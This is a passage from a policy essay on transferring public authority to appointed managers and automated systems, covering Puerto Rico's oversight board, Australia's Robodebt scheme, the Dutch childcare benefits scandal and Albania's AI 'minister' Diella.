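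It has also postponed the board's departure. The Financial Oversight and Management Board's *Oversight Board Certifies Fiscal Year 2027 Commonwealth Budget* reported that budgets had balanced on a cash basis since the board began certifying them. But a staff memo for House Republicans, Degenfelder and Hulehan's *Puerto Rico’s Fiscal Recovery Under PROMESA and the Road Ahead* (2025), treated the budget of June 2025 as the first that could count towards the four. If the next three also count, the fourth year will end in June 2029. Auditors must then confirm the result, and Puerto Rico's audited accounts have often been years late. Caro Gonzalez's *Last minute budget changes wouldn’t derail the Fiscal Oversight Board’s exit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the board still judged the first budget balanced but had to wait for the audit.

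The credit condition partly depends on the board's own work. The Financial Oversight and Management Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that adequate market access is possible only once the government has restructured all its debt. Only the board can propose a restructuring plan under the court procedure. The largest remaining case is PREPA, the public electricity company, which entered the procedure in 2017 owing more than $9 billion. In June 2026 the board offered $3 billion to the bondholders who had not settled, according to the board's *Newsletter No. 04 2026* (2026). Creditors who hold out for more can therefore also keep the board in place longer.

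Access to credit shows some signs of progress. In June 2026 the capital, San Juan, was preparing to borrow directly from capital markets, which the Financial Oversight and Management Board (2026) described as a first for a municipality since PROMESA. But a city's ability to borrow does not show that the central government can borrow on reasonable terms.

Speakers at a forum of the American Civil Liberties Union's Puerto Rico chapter argued that Congress designed the board to stay, as Cotto (2026) reported in *A 10 años de PROMESA*. The Act partly supports their argument, because the board continues unless it certifies its own exit or Congress intervenes. By contrast, an emergency order to the Bank of England lapses unless Parliament approves it. The board's members are unpaid, so they have little financial reason to stay, but they may sincerely keep finding work that they think only they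 can be trusted to finish. A vendor that judged whether officials were ready to take decisions back from its AI system would have the same difficulty, and would also risk losing its contract if it decided they were ready.

Congress can end the board by statute at any time. *H.R. 7833* (2026), a bill from two House members, would terminate it in certain circumstances. The legal power to reverse the arrangement therefore lies with Congress, where Puerto Ricans have no vote.

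### Lower debt and a disputed recovery

The board's strongest results are on debt. One restructuring exchanged $17.6 billion of bonds backed by sales tax for $12 billion of new ones. Another, which the court confirmed in January 2022, cut $34 billion of debt to $7.4 billion and preserved full pensions for most retirees. Annual debt payments fell from $4.2 billion to $1.15 billion, according to the board's report, which Pasquines (2026) summarised.

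The Financial Oversight and Management Board's *Annual Reports* put the total saving at more than $76 billion, or $38 for every dollar of the board's expenses, which implies expenses of about $2 billion. The total is less certain than the debt figures because it includes savings from spending controls, and nobody can know what the government would have spent without a board.

Economic growth is much harder to credit to the board. Montalban (2026), in *Economistas reprueban la gestión de la Junta de Supervisión Fiscal*, reports a survey in which 60% of the professionals who responded rated the board's performance unfavourably and seven in ten questioned its contribution to growth. Opinions are weak evidence of cause, especially in a decade when other events hurt the economy. Atiles (2026), in *Control Board Colonialism*, cites estimates that Hurricane María caused around $100 billion in damage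 in 2017, and blames much of the slow rebuilding on the federal response. The board caused neither problem, but it decided how much the government could spend while dealing with them.

Local institutions have gained some practice in managing public finances. In 2026 the legislature unanimously approved a reserve fund and a requirement for five-year financial plans. But Degenfelder and Hulehan noted that it also commonly passes bills against the advice of its own budget office. Many observers told Slavin (2026), for *PROMESA at 10*, that debt and budgets had improved while the political culture had not. If they are right, the board has been more successful at repairing the finances than at preparing local institutions to take over from it.

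### The dismissed board members

In August 2025, President Trump dismissed six of the seven members of Puerto Rico's oversight board. PROMESA allows a president to remove them only for cause. Three of them sued, and in October a federal judge suspended their dismissals because the government had given them no reason, notice or chance to respond.

The government dropped its appeal after the Supreme Court ruled for Cook. On 1 September 2026 the judge made her order permanent and the government did not contest it, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump’s Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026), a statement by the members' own lawyers. Trump may still try to establish cause, as Delgado (2026) noted in *The Financial Oversight and Management Board may have gained stability*.

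The dispute could delay the board's exit. In *Trump still looking to remove Puerto Rico Oversight Board members* (Slavin, 2026), one observer said the dispute gave PREPA's bondholders a reason to hold out for a better offer. Dismissing the members would not have returned any power to Puerto Rico, because Trump could have appointed replacements.

### The case for appointed managers

A government that runs out of money faces hard choices whether or not it keeps its elections. It may be unable to pay pensions or police officers, and each creditor has a reason to demand payment before the others, so someone has to divide the losses. Elected officials may also have helped to cause the crisis. Puerto Rico's Government Development Bank gave in to political pressure and lent money to cover budget deficits, according to Degenfelder and Hulehan. An outsider who does not need votes can refuse such loans,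 much as an independent central bank can refuse to cut interest rates before an election.

This argument supports control over borrowing better than control over everything else. Under Tucker's conditions, elected politicians would make the large choices about who gains and who loses. A manager who cuts services or changes the water supply makes such choices, often for people who had no part in running up the debt.

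Michigan's fiscal results were mixed. Detroit's manager took the city into bankruptcy in 2013, and it emerged the next year with about $7 billion less debt. The state ended its active oversight in 2018. But Flint, which had been under a manager from 2002 to 2004, later needed a second one, as did Hamtramck. Detroit's schools spent seven years under managers and then needed a $617 million state rescue. States send managers to the places in the worst trouble, so some failures would be likely even if the managers did well. Still, cutting costs could not bring back the residents and employers these places had lost.

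Washington, DC, is the best evidence that such a board can leave on time. Congress put the city's finances under a control board in 1995, and the board suspended its operations in 2001 after four balanced budgets, the number PROMESA also requires. Unlike Puerto Rico, Washington did not have to finish a bankruptcy first, and its growing economy made the budgets easier to balance.

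## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Critics of Flint's managers and Puerto Rico's board members knew who had made each decision, because people had made them. In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia and the Netherlands relied on automated systems to find claimants who might owe money, and the Australian system also calculated the debts. Together the two governments demanded repayment from several hundred thousand people, many of whom owed little or nothing. Public inquiries later obtained internal emails and legal advice that show how early officials heard something was wrong and how long they took to stop.

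### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits fall as a claimant's earnings rise, and the law bases the calculation on earnings in each fortnight. The tax office held earnings totals for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, spread these totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the results with the earnings claimants had reported. It treated any gap as a possible overpayment. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

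Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing. For illustration, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight before the claim | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
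| Cut in benefit each fortnight | A$0 | (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$2,600 |

This claimant reported correctly every fortnight and still appears to owe A$2,600. According to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the department also assumed that an overpayment was the claimant's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee". The total demand would be A$2,860.

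Income averaging is reliable for people with steady pay, but much less so for casual workers and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The Conversation noted that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work, so the method was least reliable for claimants who did the kind of work the law encouraged.

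The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to an official summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but a method that nearly always produces the wrong amount is a poor basis for a debt.

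### How the burden of proof moved to claimants

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years. Under the older procedure, a compliance officer reviewed the cases that looked most like overpayments and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information. Staff seldom used averaging, and usually only when the claimant agreed or other evidence suggested a regular income.

Under Robodebt, officers no longer made inquiries before the department raised a debt. The department sent the claimant an income figure and asked for an explanation. If the claimant did not reply, or the department found the reply unsatisfactory, it raised a debt. Claimants had to find the evidence themselves, although only the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers. In December 2016 the government removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts, so a claimant might need payslips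 from a job that ended long ago.

About 60% of claimants in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the letters, far more than the budget had assumed, but the department launched the scheme anyway. Some may have ignored the letters, but others never saw them. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her alleged debt of A$2,754 only when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87, because Centrelink had written to her old address (Carney, 2019).

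### Who knew that the scheme was unlawful

A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. In late 2014, at least six months before the scheme started, its lawyers warned that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with that law, and more warnings followed. LSJ, a legal magazine, dates the first warning to November, while Kyrou dates it to December.

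| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
| January 2017 | An acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | Stopped work on the advice |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent draft advice | Paid the firm but never had the advice completed |
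| March 2019 | Government lawyers thought a claimant's court case had good prospects | Took five months to ask the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave an opinion against averaging | Took five weeks to tell the minister |

The Cabinet proposal mattered most because it could have stopped the scheme before anyone received a letter. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no change in the law was needed, although the plan was the same.

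The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that the government set up in 2022, found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, has rejected the findings against him.

Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. When he examined Robodebt in early 2017, the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice. The department later sent it along with new advice that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the department's concerns. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the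 report in their defence. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a new section on legality but removed it after the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

The Ombudsman was a forum in Bovens's sense, but he depended on the departments for evidence that they had a strong reason to hide. Ministers wanted savings, and the first budget measure was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission found that pressure to deliver these savings discouraged officials from passing on bad news. That pressure does not excuse the officials who lied, but it helps explain why so many others asked no questions.

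### Why losing in the tribunal did not stop it

A claimant could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Claimants who reached the tribunal therefore had a good chance of winning.

The clearest decision came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. He had asked the department to justify averaging and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful.

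The ruling bound the department only in that case. The first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. The department did not tell those claimants or the tribunal members hearing their cases about Carney's reasoning. An appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published decision. In May 2018 an official reviewing another case the department had lost advised against appealing because an appeal would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission concluded this silence had protected the department from bad publicity.

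The department could accept losing individual cases because the losses cost it little. The 431 decisions amount to roughly one for every thousand people against whom it raised an unlawful debt. Under these rules, an appeal could correct the debt of someone with the time and confidence to complain, but everyone else kept receiving the same letters. The Administrative Review Council, an expert body, might have noticed the pattern, but the government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

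Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve important conclusions of law, can compel an agency to attend, and must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have led it to act on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, but by then the department would have been using averaging on a large scale for more than a year and a half. Kyrou also accepts that a department could offer to settle a case to avoid a ruling.

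### How Robodebt ended

Two claimants sued in the Federal Court in 2019, where the department could not keep a judgment private. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February, and officials recalculated her debt days later. The Royal Commission saw this as part of a strategy to avoid a ruling. Amato sued in June, and by October the department's barristers had advised that it had no properly arguable defence to her claim.

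On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. About a week later, the government agreed to court orders in Amato's case, conceding that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. The Canberra Times quoted the judge as saying there was "no probative material" to show that she had earned her income evenly. The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020.

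By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026), who approved the later settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives, and was confident there were other such cases.

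The scheme also failed to save money. Successive budgets had counted on A$4.77 billion in savings, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Compensation and misconduct findings

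The government began refunding debts in 2020. A first class action settled in 2021, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to settle that claim for another A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026.

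About 125,000 people have registered, so the average is A$3,800 each before the company that funded part of the litigation takes its A$35 million. Most can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

- People from whom the government collected more than they owed can take A$1,750 without providing evidence.
- People who repaid nothing, or no more than they really owed, can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them.
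- People who choose an individual assessment may receive more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric injury, but have to document their losses.

Close relatives can also claim, through individual assessment, if the debts contributed to a person's death. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028.

Some claimants objected to having to produce proof again, years later, from a time when many could not afford a doctor. Beach thought the requirement proportionate because the fund is limited. He is probably right that some test is necessary, but the people the debts harmed most may have the fewest records.

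The six people the Royal Commission referred to the federal anti-corruption agency (NACC) were Morrison and five officials, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The agency published its findings on 11 March (NACC, 2026). It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of that department, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three.

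The NACC did not refer anyone for prosecution. Withnell and Wilson had made important admissions during its investigation, but a criminal court could not use them, and the other evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The inquiries gave the public a detailed explanation, but the penalties for individuals were light. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that the other investigations the Royal Commission had recommended were also complete by April 2026.

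### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch childcare scandal involved both a harsh rule for recovering benefits and a computer model that helped choose whom to check. Working parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate, and settles the final amount later. Parents have to pay the rest of the bill themselves and keep proof.

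For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit is €10,000, and the parents should pay €2,000 but can prove only €1,500. They have shown that the childminder received €11,500, or 95.8% of the bill. Under a proportionate rule they would keep 95.8% of the benefit and repay about €417, but under the authority's rule they would have to repay the full €10,000.

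A mistake over several years could therefore leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused standard repayment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, often on little evidence, and some families lost their homes.

### The risk model and the nationality data

From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model did not show officials why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

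In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality to score risk was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority needed to know only whether an applicant was living in the country lawfully. Officials had also used nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still held data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. It stopped using nationality to score risk in October 2018. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, which taxpayers ultimately paid.

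The all-or-nothing recovery rule explains more of the financial ruin, while the model explains more of the unequal treatment. Without the model, which affected who came under suspicion, the authority would still have ruined families, because it also selected them in other ways. In the best-known investigation, a team of officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers at once. Without the rule, the model would still have subjected foreign parents to unfair checks, but a parent who had made a small mistake would have faced a small bill. Nobody has established how many of the victims came to officials' attention only because of the model.

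### The Dutch courts and the fall of the cabinet

The Netherlands' highest court for benefit cases, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for most of the 2010s, and lower courts generally followed it. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State ruled that the authority could take account of what parents had paid and reduce the amount it reclaimed. Parliament had not changed the law, so the earlier harshness was partly the judges' choice. The court acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

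The two countries' courts and tribunals failed claimants in different ways. Australian tribunal members often reached the right answer, but their decisions had no effect on other cases. The Dutch court could settle the law for everyone, but for years it ruled against the parents. In 2020, however, a Dutch court struck down another system, SyRI, which searched for welfare fraud using indicators that the government kept secret (Mark and Morison, *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, 2025).

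In March 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, also warned that it had treated the parents in the Eindhoven case wrongly and advised it to compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and Parliament did not learn of it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority's handling of the same case.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to an unprecedented injustice. In January 2021 prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Later that month, on 15 January, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned, in a clear admission of responsibility. An election was already due in March. Rutte's party won it, and he eventually formed another government with the same four parties.

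The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the size of the original debt. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The cabinet set aside about €500 million in early 2020, but by 2022 the expected cost had passed €5 billion, and later estimates were higher. The flat payment reached many families quickly, but officials then had to assess claims for further losses individually, which was much slower. In 2025 the government expected this to take until at least 2027.

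### From warning to repair

The Australian dates below run from the first legal advice to the last expected compensation payment. The Dutch dates track the all-or-nothing rule because it caused most of the financial harm.

| Interval | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to suspension | November 2014 to November 2019: 5 years | March 2017 to October 2019: 2 years 7 months |
| Suspension to admission | About a week | October 2019 to January 2021: 15 months |
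| Admission to repair | November 2019 to July 2028 (expected): 8 years 8 months | January 2021 to at least 2027: 6 years or more |

The Dutch wait before suspension is a minimum estimate, because parents and their lawyers had complained before Palmen wrote her memo. In Australia, loud public criticism began only in December 2016, so ministers who learned of the problem from newspapers had about three years to act, while the official who received the 2014 advice had five years.

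Australia deserves limited credit for its quick admission. The government was about to face Amato in court with no good argument, and it conceded her case without admitting everything officials had known. The Dutch government had apologised to some of the Eindhoven parents in 2019, but took much longer to accept that the injustice was general.

Repairing the harm took longest in both countries. A computer can apply one formula to hundreds of thousands of people, but the harm differs from person to person. One person may have paid a false debt without much trouble, while another lost a home or a marriage because of it. To compensate them fairly, officials have to work out from old records what happened to each person. In Australia, they also had to obtain new claims from people who had good reason to distrust the government's letters.

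### Were these failures of technology?

Many critics say that law and politics caused both scandals and the computers were incidental. Much of the evidence supports them. Averaging income takes a single division, and Australian staff had done it by hand for years. The department expanded its use in July 2015, a year before it launched the online system. In 2017 the government added a manual step before the system could average a claimant's income, but the resulting debts were just as unlawful. In the Netherlands, people wrote the recovery rule, judges upheld it, and a team of officials chose the Eindhoven parents.

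Better software would not have solved the problem in either country. In Australia, a program that divided annual income by 26 more accurately would have produced the same false debts. The Dutch model could have ignored nationality and still sent parents who made minor errors into a process that demanded they repay the full benefit.

Automation made it possible to pursue far more people. The Australian department had a backlog of some 860,000 discrepancies between its records and tax data, and it could not have paid officers to investigate each one in the old way. Leaving out the investigation made weak cases about as cheap to pursue as strong ones, but it also removed the stage at which an officer might have called an employer and found that the claimant had stopped work in December.

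Staff could still notice mistakes. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, repeatedly told her managers that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, but her warnings changed nothing. Keeping experienced staff would therefore not have been enough unless managers listened to them.

The department saved less on staff than it appeared to, because the online service worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to answer calls. The government did not want to add permanent staff, so labour-hire companies did much of the work, and some workers felt unprepared for distressed callers. The government had stopped the slow process of investigating each case before it knew whether the replacement worked.

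Mark and Morison count both scandals as failures of algorithmic decision-making, a category they define by what a system decides rather than how advanced it is. This makes sense for questions of authority, because a claimant facing a false debt is in much the same position whether a spreadsheet or a neural network produced it. The category is less useful for finding a remedy, because Australia's income averaging needed a lawful basis, while the Dutch model also needed scrutiny of what it had learned from its data.

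Some of the proposed remedies apply to any automated decision system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit these systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. Disclosure has been slow in the Netherlands. According to Mark and Morison, auditors found in 2024 that only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies reported were in the national register.

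## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania named an AI system, Diella, as a government minister before the system had decided anything. By contrast, the Australian and Dutch governments let computers affect hundreds of thousands of benefit claims without giving the computers any official standing.

A government's announcement that it has handed over authority is different from an actual transfer, which happens when someone or something else begins to determine the outcome. Either can occur without the other. Albania has announced a great deal but so far transferred very little, whereas at the Dutch student-grants agency the computer took over decisions years before any statute recognised the change.

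### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which is under the prime minister's authority, built it with Microsoft, which supplied language models from OpenAI. AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide Diella's answers. The first version told people in text which service they needed. A later one added speech and an animated woman in traditional dress. By mid-2025 people had used Diella to obtain more than 36,000 documents, although the portal's existing software produced them.

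The chatbot did useful work by helping people find the right form. Online applications have replaced an older system of bribes for documents and appointments, according to a New York Times article that Alfapress reposted. But helping with forms did not give the chatbot any power over the people who used it.

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced on 11 September 2025 that Diella would join his new cabinet and help make public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, "100% free of corruption". According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would independently assess every bid. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's argument that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. That is true of the software, but the people who write its instructions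 and choose its data can still take bribes.

A month later, the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot". He later told DW that there was still no public evidence that it was an autonomous decision-maker.

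### What the decree says

On 15 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet that did not include Diella. His decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister. DW reported that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, said an AI minister had no constitutional basis because an algorithm cannot answer to citizens as a minister must.

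The wording of the decree partly avoids this objection. The decree only gives a task to the prime minister, so anyone who asked a court to strike down the appointment of a machine would have to show where the decree makes one. The constitutional case would be much stronger if Diella voted in cabinet or signed orders.

Ordinary law leaves a wider gap. Hazizaj noted that the data protection and civil service laws do not define how AI may operate in government or who is legally accountable for it. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) also calls for a legal framework. Without one, it is unclear whether Rama's responsibility for Diella's "functioning" makes him answerable for a particular contract it helps to award.

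### The parliamentary session of September 2025

Parliament met on 18 September to debate the new government's programme and vote on the cabinet. Rama used part of his time to show a video of Diella. Its script presented the system as a helper that would not replace people (Fortune, 2025) and as "constitutional" though not human. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate. Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party voted for the government, and the opposition did not vote.

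Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for government theft. The opposition also disputed the May election that had produced this parliament, so its protest was about more than AI.

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used Diella as a distraction, and that the opposition had debated an avatar when it should have debated the government's programme. The opposition shares the blame, because it could have used the time to question Rama. Whatever he intended, parliament approved a government with almost no discussion of its plans. That weakened the government's input legitimacy, even though Diella had no power over the vote.

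### The investigation into the agency

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, accused AKSHI's leaders of helping a criminal group control the agency's tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that SPAK accused eight people, including two men alleged to have created the group, one of whom is the businessman Ergys Agasi.

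IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash.

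Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They have also charged two owners of technology companies. An indictment would bring the four to trial, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of them.

Police arrested Agasi late that month after several months of searching, according to Albanian Insider Agency's *Nga tenderat te grupi kriminal dhe pastrimi i parave* (2026). By early October the High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report twice a month, as Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported. She spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office on 12 October. The investigation was still open, and no court had reached a verdict.

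Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. This goes further than the charges, because Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with the system. The government's defenders also point out that the authorities exposed the scandal.

The case still weakens the promise of incorruptible tenders. Rama presented software as a way to avoid relying on honest officials, but the public would have to rely on the honesty of the agency that sets it up. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* explains that if nobody can audit the system, corrupt officials could alter its code or training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace, which would be safer for them than making a corrupt deal in person.

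The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. This makes it hard to judge what an audit could find. Prime Minister Rama is responsible for Diella and has authority over AKSHI, so an auditor outside his control would offer more protection.

### The plan of November 2026

In 2025 Rama promised that AI would power 95% of procurement by 2026. He expected the system to be fully operational by the end of that year, according to Tirfax News. In October 2026 another minister said the government would start using AI in procurement that autumn, as Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported. On 17 November Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system.

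The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's text of his speech, describes what Diella would do. A public body that wants to buy something has to write a technical specification, set a cost limit, invite bids and evaluate them. Diella is to oversee the specifications, the cost limits and the evaluation. The system would also give each firm a virtual file linked to more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. The government says humans will still make the decisions.

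Diella's contribution to the launch was a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

The more immediate change will move purchasing work from some people to others. A specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, will help ministries and other institutions plan and carry out their purchases, with advice from the United Nations procurement agency, UNOPS. Such a body can employ better experts than each ministry could, and auditors can watch it more easily. But a criminal group that gained control of it would reach far more contracts than it could through a single ministry.

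### Who would decide a tender

Suppose a ministry wants to buy 500 laptops and five firms bid. Diella checks the bids against the specification, scores them and ranks Firm A first. A committee of officials reads the assessment and signs the contract with Firm A, so legally the committee has made the decision.

Its members have good reasons to follow the ranking. If Firm A delivers poor laptops, they can say that they relied on a system the prime minister had called incorruptible. If they choose Firm B, they have to explain why, and people may suspect that Firm B paid them. Most officials would probably come to approve the ranking without anyone telling them to. The outcome would then depend on how the system weighs price against quality, and somebody at AKSHI or a contractor would have set those weights.

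Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that Rama has also said a "very high percentage" of the process will not involve humans. The committee might therefore know little about the bids beyond what the assessment contains.

If committees accepted 990 of 1,000 rankings, Diella's rankings might nearly always be right, or the members might not be reading the bids. The government could find out by asking some committees to score the bids before they see the ranking. If their scores often differed from Diella's, while committees that had seen the ranking almost always accepted it, Diella would in practice be choosing the winners.

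An official could rig a tender by requiring a type of repair service that only one supplier offers, and even a perfect evaluator would then choose that supplier. Rama's plan addresses this problem better than his original promise did, because it also covers the specifications and cost limits. But it would give Diella influence over what the state buys and how much it is willing to pay, so officials who routinely accepted Diella's assessments would give up much more power.

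### The government's case for reform

Rama presented the system as the next step in a reform that was already working. He gave these figures in November:

| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without competition | 2.4% in 2025 | 31% in Albania in 2012 |
| Contracts with only one bid | 23% | 32.3% in the EU in 2025 |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU |
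| SIGMA's rating for public procurement | 81 out of 100 | Highest in the region |

SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD, assesses public administration. Its rating is stronger evidence than the share of contracts that small firms win because, as Rama acknowledged, the EU's economy is structured differently from Albania's.

The practical case for the reform is strong. Shared records would save firms time and give officials fewer chances to ask for bribes, and standard electronic notices would make tenders easier to compare. Albania also hopes to join the EU by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption before then.

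Rama compared procurement scandals to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not. He is right that a few scandals cannot show how the whole system performs. But a rigged tender is usually harder to detect than a failed operation, because the people who rig it try to make it look normal. A tender with one real bid and one sham bid would count as competitive in Rama's figures. Threats like those the prosecutors allege could also make a disputed tender look uncontested.

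The percentages are also based on the number of procedures or contracts, not their value, so a few large contracts could be worth more than many small ones. Former deputy prime minister Belinda Balluku faces trial in a separate case over allegations involving €400 million in public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026).

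The fall in uncompetitive procedures since 2012 came before Diella had any part in awarding contracts. It is evidence that conventional reforms can help, but gives little reason to think an AI minister would add to them.

### How a title can blur responsibility

Suppose Firm B believes the laptop contract was rigged. The committee says it followed Diella's assessment, AKSHI says it only supplied a tool, and Rama says humans make the decisions. All three could be true, and Firm B would still not know whose decision to challenge. Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Calling the algorithm a minister makes it harder to tell who is in charge, because it directs complaints at something parliament cannot penalise.

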